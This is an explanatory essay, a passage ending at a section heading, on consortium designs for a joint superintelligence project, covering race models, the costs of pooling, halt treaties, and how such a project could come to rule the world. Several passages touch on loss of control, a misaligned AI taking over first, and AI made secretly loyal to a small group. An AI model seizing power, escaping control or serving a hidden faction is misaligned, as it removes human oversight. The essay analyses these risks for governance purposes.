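# Consortium Models for a Joint Superintelligence Project with a Limited Mandate

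## What a joint superintelligence project is and what limits its mandate

A joint superintelligence project is an arrangement in which several governments or companies develop very advanced AI together instead of competing. They can merge their work into one organisation, or keep separate projects and advance them in step under common rules. Either arrangement is a consortium, and its sponsors are the parties that fund it and have a say in it. The sponsors also set the project's mandate, meaning its powers and the limits on them. A limited mandate covers only a few powers, such as training AI systems and deciding when to release them. The opposite extreme is a world-government mandate, which is the authority to make and enforce general rules for all states.

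So far such consortia exist only as proposals. The most detailed is "Intelsat for AGI", a plan for a US-led project modelled on the satellite body Intelsat. It appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. The author expected to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" but included them to give others something concrete to criticise.

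### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Forethought defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, regardless of cost. A system that could do every office job but cost more to run than the staff it replaced would be AGI under the second definition but not the first. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the arrival of AGI starts a five-year clock for replacing the project's interim rules, so a looser definition could start the clock years earlier. Forethought's stricter definition also fits the subject better, since AI that undercuts human labour everywhere is what would shift power between states.

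Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program that can beat every living player is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this process as a loop. More capable models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so yields still more capable models. The key question is whether the loop speeds up even with a fixed stock of computers. If researchers need large computing runs to test their ideas, the extra labour has to wait for machines and the loop slows. Davidson thinks this may yet happen and calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

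The best early evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Even if the pace has doubled, it would have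 to keep rising to produce an explosion.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives examples: the first project to reach superintelligence might disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from building their own. The EA Forum (2020) entry on the term adds that such an advantage is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice now. How much a lead in time matters also depends on the pace of research. Three months mean little while progress is slow, but if research ran ten times faster, they would contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

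Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, so others can now run that model without asking Moonshot, and Moonshot can't recall the copies. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to the models.

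A model specification is the document in which developers set out how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Under Forethought's proposal, the project's sponsors would use the specification to rule out, for example, an AI loyal to any single country or person. A sponsor needs a say over both the weights and the specification, because a veto on releasing the weights gives little protection if someone else can change whom the system obeys. Forethought lists both among the major decisions that require more than a simple majority.

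### Singleton, multipolar order, consortium

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and would have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

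A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because following it is advantageous. A singleton could contain a great variety of groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. It could also do very little, as with a machine that guarantees security but is almost undetectable in daily life.

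This quiet singleton is a difficult case for anyone designing a consortium, because a project with a short list of tasks can still be a singleton. A project is a singleton if no one else can overrule it. A joint project with two modest powers and an unassailable lead would therefore be one, however narrow its founding documents. So a designer has to ask both what is on the list and what the sponsors could still do if the project ignored it.

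Bostrom's argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. Many independent powers may be unable to call off an arms race that all of them would rather avoid, and such races are costly even when no war follows. The argument against is that everything would depend on a single power. Today a state with a ruinous government loses people to emigration and falls behind its competitors. Its neighbours may intervene, and its citizens can see better societies abroad and copy them. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, and left open whether that would be good.

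In a multipolar order, such as the present one, several independent states and companies develop advanced AI and none can command the rest. This preserves the outside checks that a singleton would remove, but also the races between developers. A large national project doesn't by itself end this order. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Such a project would have one sponsor, so it wouldn't be a consortium, and the order would stay multipolar for as long as other countries could keep up or resist.

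A consortium with a limited mandate aims to coordinate states on building superintelligence and leave the rest of politics to them. "Limited" can mean two things. Sponsors can limit the project's powers, so that it may train and sell AI but may not tax or police anyone. They can also limit how much say the smaller sponsors have in it. The core idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is the second kind of limit. The US runs the project day to day, and other countries get meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions. Forethought argues, plausibly, that this makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. But it doesn't limit what the project may do to the rest of the world, which requires separate clauses.

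### Building and ruling

Proposals often fail to separate the question of who builds the system from the question of who may give orders to the world once it exists. Bostrom (2025) makes a related distinction in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which describes a model where companies with shareholders from all over the world would develop AGI. Bostrom notes that ownership and control of the project are only "half of the governance picture". The other half is the rules that governments impose on how the AGI sector operates.

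Creating a joint laboratory settles who builds a superintelligence, but not what they may do with it. If ten governments pay for one set of data centres and train a superintelligence there, the laboratory's budget and staffing rules don't determine whether they may use it to disarm a hostile state or shut down a training run in a country that never joined. Forethought says the project's purpose is to build advanced AI that benefits everyone and to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" of the technology. Unless the sponsors confine that phrase to the project's own models, the second aim requires ruling over how other people use AI, wherever they are. A project with a big enough lead might also come to rule regardless of what its sponsors had written.

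An international organisation gets its powers from a founding treaty, which states negotiate, sign, and ratify under their own constitutions. The treaty creates the organisation's governing bodies, lists what each may do, and specifies who pays and who votes. Because the organisation has no population or territory of its own, its officials can use only the powers that member states gave it, though courts sometimes read further powers into the treaty. States that do not join generally have no obligations to the organisation. Forethought's draft treaty follows this pattern. Members would empower the new body to hire companies to develop AGI and to own the resulting models. They would also promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the body approved and could check that the model would be unable to automate much of AI research.

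Treaties can create very different bodies. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs a shared facility. Its member states fund the accelerators and decide together what to build next, but CERN can't order France or Germany to change a law or close a plant. The United Nations Security Council can command states. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions, so it can impose sanctions that a country must apply even if that country had no vote on them. Forethought's body would mostly resemble CERN, but it would have one power like the Security Council's, which is to refuse its members' training runs. That power would be hard to leave out, because a pure shared laboratory would leave every sponsor free to build a rival system at home, and the members would keep racing each other. So even a narrow consortium needs some authority over states, and the difficulty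 in drafting its treaty is keeping that authority from growing.

### Who develops frontier AI in December 2026

Companies currently build the most advanced AI, and the leading ones are American. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) still described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", though under pressure from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only public models, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's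 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). AI also does a growing share of AI research. At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

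According to Bostrom, no national government or international body was publicly known to operate a frontier project as of mid-2025. Governments that wanted a consortium would therefore have to hire the companies, buy them, compel them through regulation or take them over. The closest Chinese competitor would be about three months behind when they started.

### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone designing such a consortium, or judging someone else's design, has to settle roughly the following, in this order:

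1. Whether to pool at all, given what merging does to a race.
2. How seriously to take the chance that the joint project comes to govern the world.
3. Whether to merge development into one project or keep separate projects in step.
4. Whom to admit as sponsors, and how to divide the votes.
5. Which powers to write into the mandate and which to rule out.
6. How to make the limits hold against the strongest sponsor.
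7. What to offer outsiders and ask of them, and how to get the needed parties to sign.

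## Deciding whether to pool: what merging does to a race

A developer that stops to test its system is the only one to lose ground, but everyone suffers if it doesn't stop and the system escapes control. So developers in a race tend to take less care than they would choose together. Merging tackles this directly, because merged teams gain nothing by beating each other. This is the main argument for a consortium over the present multipolar order. How much merging helps depends mostly on who stays outside and on whether extra care would make the system safe.

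### A race in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a small game in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
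4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety. At μ = 1, the least capable team can match the most capable one by dropping every precaution.

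Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

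When μ = 1 and five teams hate losing (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Merging until only two teams remain lowers it to 50%. If the five stay separate but mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), it falls to 60%. With both changes, the teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. A consortium can reduce both the number of teams and e, by absorbing competitors and by promising outsiders enough of the gains that they have less reason to fear losing.

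Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With μ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 83% | 67% | 72% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 67% | 42% |

If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks because they can't win otherwise. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were more careful than that, the second team would have reason to drop its precautions and overtake it. A leader with a close rival can therefore take almost no precautions.

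Assuming ignorance was reasonable in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. It fits less well in December 2026, when public benchmarks measure the gap between American and Chinese models in days. The bottom row, where every team knows everything, is now the better guide. There, going from five hostile teams to two reduces risk by only 17 percentage points, compared with 30 when the teams know nothing.

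For some parameter values in the model, merging teams raises the risk of disaster. When ability counts for far more than corner-cutting (μ = 5), e is 0.5, and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams but only 1.3% with five. Five teams are safer because only weak teams take chances, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The finding on information comes from the 2013 model, in which teams can't make agreements. Secrecy may help rivals in that position, but it hurts rivals who have a deal, because a firm that is keeping to a bargain needs to see that its rival is doing the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Members of a consortium would therefore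 want to see each other's work.

### Merging, or only holding back

The teams in the 2013 model can choose how careful to be, but not whether to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses makes its system fully safe but loses ground. Each state values its own safe win at 1 and a safe win by its rival at 1 − W, so W plays the same role as enmity. Both states lose C if control of a superintelligence is lost, and C can be larger than the prize.

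Let C be how bad losing control would be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1. The safety level of a state that races, s, is 0.85, and q is the state's chance of losing if both do the same thing. B measures how much racing improves the odds and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A second formula gives the threshold for pausing while the rival races. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

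Unequal states stop racing at different values of C. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Persuading Washington of the danger therefore wouldn't be enough if Beijing were behind and still preferred to race.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that rising concern about AI is making this more likely. Their evidence for the trend is opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of the value of C in a government's own calculations. In their model, one state still wins and collects the prize even when both "pause", so the mathematics describes very careful building at least as well as a moratorium.

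The model doesn't include a joint project, but its formulas show what one could do. If the sponsors shared the gains so fully that a state lost only a tenth of the prize when a rival won safely (W = 0.1), both thresholds for equal states would fall below zero. The states would then take full care however little they feared losing control, provided they believed the promise to share.

Sharing matters even more in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). In that model, the follower gets a share S of the project's value and the leader gets the rest. A disaster would be equally likely and equally damaging for both, so it doesn't affect a developer's choice between leading and following. Leading is worthwhile when the project's value exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the leader's sunk cost and π is the chance that the safety work has succeeded. With I = 1 and π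 = 0.5, the threshold is 2 if the follower gets nothing, 4 if it gets a quarter and 10 if it gets 40%. With an equal split, leading is not worthwhile at any project value.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, fear deters a state from racing because its own haste adds to the danger, but in the second model it doesn't, because the rival would run the same risk anyway. An official who believes the second model will race however frightened they are, unless someone offers a fair split. The proposed remedy amounts to a small consortium, in which two rivals pool computing power, data and discoveries and check on each other without a third party.

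Neither model allows safety research to speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a two-player model of the same type, also uses a constant rate of safety improvement and lists this as a limitation. A joint project might raise that rate by pooling safety staff and budgets.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that, on these premises, both states would rather hold back together than race. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If the project's makers lost control of the system, they would face something stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, the few people running it could overpower their own country's institutions.

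Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table yields this game only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth 3, the threshold would be one in two.

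One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how trust can fail. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the US considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own. They propose inspection, which they expect to work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That is doubtful now that companies use close relatives of the models they sell to do AI research.

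In any case, their argument supports only restraint, since by "cooperation" they mean a verified agreement that nobody builds superintelligence. A joint laboratory that included every great power would remove the motive for an attack, but the other two dangers would remain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, W is smaller than the racers think, and racing and joint projects are both somewhat less urgent.

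The same two authors and a third wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). It argues, without a formal model, that a country that races might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. The paper finds little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and warns that American talk of a race could provoke one. It is lukewarm on pooling because an international monopoly would meet some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy.

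Rendall and colleagues have more hope for shared safety research. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend). The US did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research doesn't require a merger, and could start while governments were still arguing about one. Dung is also a co-author of the moratorium model, so the three papers shouldn't count as three independent opinions against racing.

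### Bostrom's wider case for collaboration

Bostrom's case for collaboration in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) goes beyond safety. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, he argues that collaboration would also slow progress enough for people to respond sensibly, spread ideas about safety, avoid damage from conflict and lead to a fairer outcome. Someone who expects enormous wealth may give up little by sharing it, because extra resources are worth less to people the more they already have. Bostrom adds that this may no longer hold if future wealth can buy things people don't tire of so easily, such as more time.

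Starting early helps because parties find it easier to agree on equal terms when they don't know which of them will benefit most. But at that stage hardly anyone takes the project seriously enough to negotiate. By December 2026 much of that uncertainty has gone. The leading companies are American, and the US would give up more by signing now than it would have in 2014.

Bostrom also thought that an international project might warrant security measures that are almost infeasible, including near-complete isolation from the outside world. Such measures would be hard to maintain in a consortium that sells AI services and answers to several governments.

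In comments printed in the guide, Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability trade off as neatly as the race model assumes. Customers may prefer reliable systems, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. If so, a careful team doesn't always fall behind, and merging removes a smaller danger than the table suggests. Brundage also notes that a secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process.

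### What pooling costs

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain. They considered a project closely tied to the US government, so parts of their argument change when there are several sponsors.

A merged project would probably be slower, more bureaucratic and less inventive. Whether that is a drawback depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Bostrom counts slower progress as a benefit, but a board that took three months to approve a training run would use up a lead as short as the present one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* feared that the software would be late and full of bugs, as it often is in large projects, and suggested that one small team write the system while outside teams study it for flaws.

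**A harder race with outsiders.** Combining Western computing power could lengthen the lead over China and make it easier to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. An American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. In the race model, merging could lower the number of teams (n) but raise the hostility between them (e). In the bottom row of the table, the risk is 67% both for five teams at e = 0.5 and for two teams at e = 1, so the added hostility would cancel the gain from having fewer teams.

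**One attempt at alignment.** How much of a drawback this is depends on whether people can recover from a failure. If each project had an independent 10% chance of losing control for good, one project would carry a 10% risk and five would carry 41%. But if failures were small and visible, the other four could learn from the first one to fail and do better. Hadshar and Davidson add that competitors inspect each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would have no such pressure from outside, and its mistakes would reach everyone who relied on its models.

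Merging projects could make their secrets easier or harder to steal. Some weak points, such as separate security systems, multiply with the number of projects, while others, such as staff and buildings, grow with total size. One large project would have more money for defence but would attract more determined thieves, and Hadshar and Davidson couldn't say which effect would be larger. They think merging is more likely to stop minor thieves than China, which has the most skill and would have the most motive. In a consortium, each sponsor will also want its own people inside, which would give more people access to secrets.

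For Hadshar and Davidson, the deciding argument against merging is that it concentrates power. Without rivals, fewer outsiders have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as AI that someone has made secretly loyal to a small group. The project has less need to sell its best systems, so everyone else has weaker tools. It also grows closer to the government. Charters can counter some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt and resell the models, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But officials can repeal such rules, whereas competing companies must keep selling good products to survive. Having several sponsors would make it harder for one government to capture the project, but it wouldn't replace the lost competitors. In the extreme case, the project might come to govern the world.

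Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and accept that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. Someone who put it at 40% and expected merging to halve it might reasonably tolerate a good deal of concentrated power. If the risk started at 5%, halving it would lower it by only 2.5 percentage points.

### The case for building nothing yet

Some people think that nobody should build superintelligence now, alone or together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent it. The US and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitored those above 10^22. Forethought's cap for members is a thousand times higher than the treaty's ban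 threshold and doesn't bind the joint project.

The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would ban research into better training methods as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that such research cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in five years developers could match a training run of 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^21, below even the monitoring threshold.

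The halt could last for decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, or once there was a globally monitored project that proceeded with due caution. So Scher and colleagues' objection to a joint laboratory may be partly about timing.

Their objection to building one now is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and adding more governments to the board won't change that. This problem doesn't arise in the 2013 race model, because any team in it can be completely safe if it is willing to fall behind. Suppose instead that the best known methods reach only s = 0.4. In the no-information case with μ = 1 and e = 1, two rival teams would choose 0.5 but can reach only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%, the same as for a single merged project.

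The same objection applies to any treaty that caps training for everyone except a joint laboratory, as the MAGIC proposal for a single global developer would. If nobody can make a training run above the cap safe, the laboratory can't either. An exemption makes sense only if the laboratory would take precautions that work and that competitors would skip.

The usual reply is that a monopoly would have time to stop. Forethought wants the joint project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. It thinks even pauses of a few months each could make a great difference. The bottom row of the race model supports this up to a point, since a leader can take more safety precautions as its lead grows. Without a joint project, the US has little lead to give up. Scher and colleagues guessed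 in 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, an estimate that already looks generous.

A few months would be enough only if AI could do most of the alignment research many times faster than people. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would succeed. The early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, or may be misaligned, and stronger ones pose the danger that the research is meant to remove. The project would also have to spend those months on the research. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and sponsors who had paid for that would want their returns, so they would need to agree on the conditions for stopping before they spent the money.

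Enforcing a halt would also require broad powers. Enforcers would have to find existing chips, inspect data centres, question researchers, sanction countries that refused to join and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. This mandate would be closer to a world government's than a joint laboratory's would be, although a consortium that wanted a monopoly would need some of the same powers. Scher and colleagues admit the danger of authoritarian abuse but consider the present course worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also concede that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement to halt. Both a halt and a consortium would need reliable records of where the large stocks of chips are and how they are being used, so governments could start compiling these records before choosing between the two.

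## How a joint project could become a world government

Merging projects concentrates power, and at the extreme, sponsors who wanted only to build AI might end up founding a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that this could happen without anyone planning it. Forethought published the same note as *AGI and World Government*. The argument has four steps:

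1. Assume that people can align AGI at all. The project then has to choose a model specification. The obvious arrangement gives its governing board the last word, both where the text is unclear and when someone wants to change it. The board therefore controls how the project's AI behaves, along with any systems which that AI goes on to build.
2. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence.
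3. The project's lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, unless others act quickly to check it. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, or claim the resources of space and keep everyone else out.
4. The board now decides what happens to the rest of the world. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing the model weights or giving them to political leaders, but only if it chose to.

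This could happen whatever the treaty allows, because the board's power would come from commanding the AI. The easiest way to prevent it is therefore through the AI's specification. MacAskill and Hadshar treat the board's final authority as the default, but sponsors could, for example, train the AI to refuse certain orders even from a unanimous board. That would achieve little if the board could amend the specification by an ordinary vote.

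MacAskill and Hadshar call their note work in progress and give no probability for the scenario. They claim only that the evidence can't rule it out. Bottlenecks might prevent it by slowing AI progress until competitors catch up, or a misaligned AI might take over first.

### Speed, duration and concentration

How much power the board gets depends on how fast the intelligence explosion goes, how long it lasts and how much of it the project can manage alone. The faster it goes, the less time everyone else has to react.

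How long a research speedup lasts determines how capable the final systems are and whether rivals can catch up. Suppose a project is three months ahead of its rival when its research speeds up to ten times the old pace, and the rival speeds up in the same way when it reaches the same point. If each speedup lasts two months, the project's lead peaks at 21 months of progress at the old pace, but falls back to three months of progress within five months of the start. The lead exceeds a year of progress for only about three months. If the speedups don't end, the lead grows to 30 months of progress and stays there.

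Concentration matters because anyone the project relies on can refuse to help. If progress requires new chips, the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could stop it, but outsiders have nothing to withhold if better software on existing computers is enough.

### What the 2026 evidence shows about speed

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace is the most direct evidence on speed. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth about six months of progress at the earlier pace, which is unlikely to be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Whether a lead that short could ever be enough depends on whether the pace keeps rising.

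In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its report. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose better methods had supplied 60% of the earlier progress. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra's range is two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that range, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at a higher pace, so Cotra guesses that labour now has to rise about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds,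 a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The same formula shows how the loop could weaken. If experiments matter as much as labour, a hundredfold rise in labour makes methods improve only ten times as fast. Davidson thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power would impose a stricter limit, capping the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some methods may also emerge only at larger training scales, which extra researchers can't provide. But even a cap might not protect the rest of the world, since five times today's pace would be about ten times the old pace.

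METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. AI systems' weak judgment could also be a bottleneck. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction calls for similar judgment, and the intelligence explosion will be slower if AI systems have to wait for people to choose.

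Forecasters disagree about how much to conclude from this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November 2026, even with its most aggressive settings, and they haven't settled why it was wrong. Davidson is less confident that progress will keep accelerating. Anyone designing a consortium should therefore treat a fast explosion as a real possibility.

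Evidence on concentration is thinner. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently thinks competitors could use what it knows. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe the weights. Both points suggest that a lead would not last. However, outsiders may not anticipate an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the current speed-up is clear only in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models. A government that watched only public releases might notice too late to act.

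### More checks inside, fewer outside

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it and take it over. A government that builds AGI alone has no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold components for making chips, until it shared the model weights.

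A consortium weakens these threats. It has more military power than any one member, it could include the countries that supply the components, and some governments that might have opposed the project would belong to it. So a consortium may be more likely than a single country to gain the power to rule, because its members include parties who could have prevented that. The effect would be weaker for the eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider the most likely members (the US, Canada, the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia), because they don't include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

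MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a consortium, because they are more worried about autocracy than about a world government as such. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They illustrate this with a very simple model in which there is a 20% chance at any time that a democratic country's leader has authoritarian impulses. If n leaders would have to collude to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them have such impulses is 0.2 to the power n, which is 4% for two leaders and 0.16% for four.

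The relevant n is the number of governments needed to take control, not the number of members. If one country runs the data centres and can ignore the board, n is 1, however many members the project has. The model also assumes that leaders go bad independently of each other. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the note, objects that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. Once national elections decided who controlled the project, voters might treat them as parts of one global contest, and the same movement could win in several countries at once.

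Even a modest correlation between leaders' authoritarian impulses makes a large difference. Suppose an authoritarian wave is under way 20% of the time, and each leader's chance of having such impulses is 60% during a wave and 10% otherwise. Each leader's average chance is still 20%, but the chance that four leaders all have them is 2.6%, about sixteen times what it would be if the leaders were independent. If the arrangement lasted 50 years and the countries drew new leaders every five, the chance of this happening at least once would be 23%, compared with under 2% for independent leaders. These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, since four such leaders might not agree on which of them should rule.

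Internal checks depend on the project's cooperation, while external checks such as a rival's army exist whether or not its board approves. A member's veto works only while the staff and the AI honour it, and the staff matter less if the AI can run and guard its own data centres. Sponsors who give up external checks for internal ones are therefore relying on the project's design to provide the restraint that the balance of power now provides. A supplier country could keep some of its outside leverage after joining if the treaty left it free to stop deliveries.

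Another commenter on the note, damc4, doubts that democratic governments are much safer than companies here. No elected official has ever had the chance to seize so much power so quickly, so the record of democracies is little evidence of how one would behave. MacAskill and Hadshar concede part of this in a footnote, saying that government-led development might concentrate power because governments face fewer checks than companies. But they also expect a government to step in if a company gets close to AGI. In that case, refusing to plan a consortium would lead to a hasty national project rather than keep AGI private.

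### A coalition of democracies or the whole world

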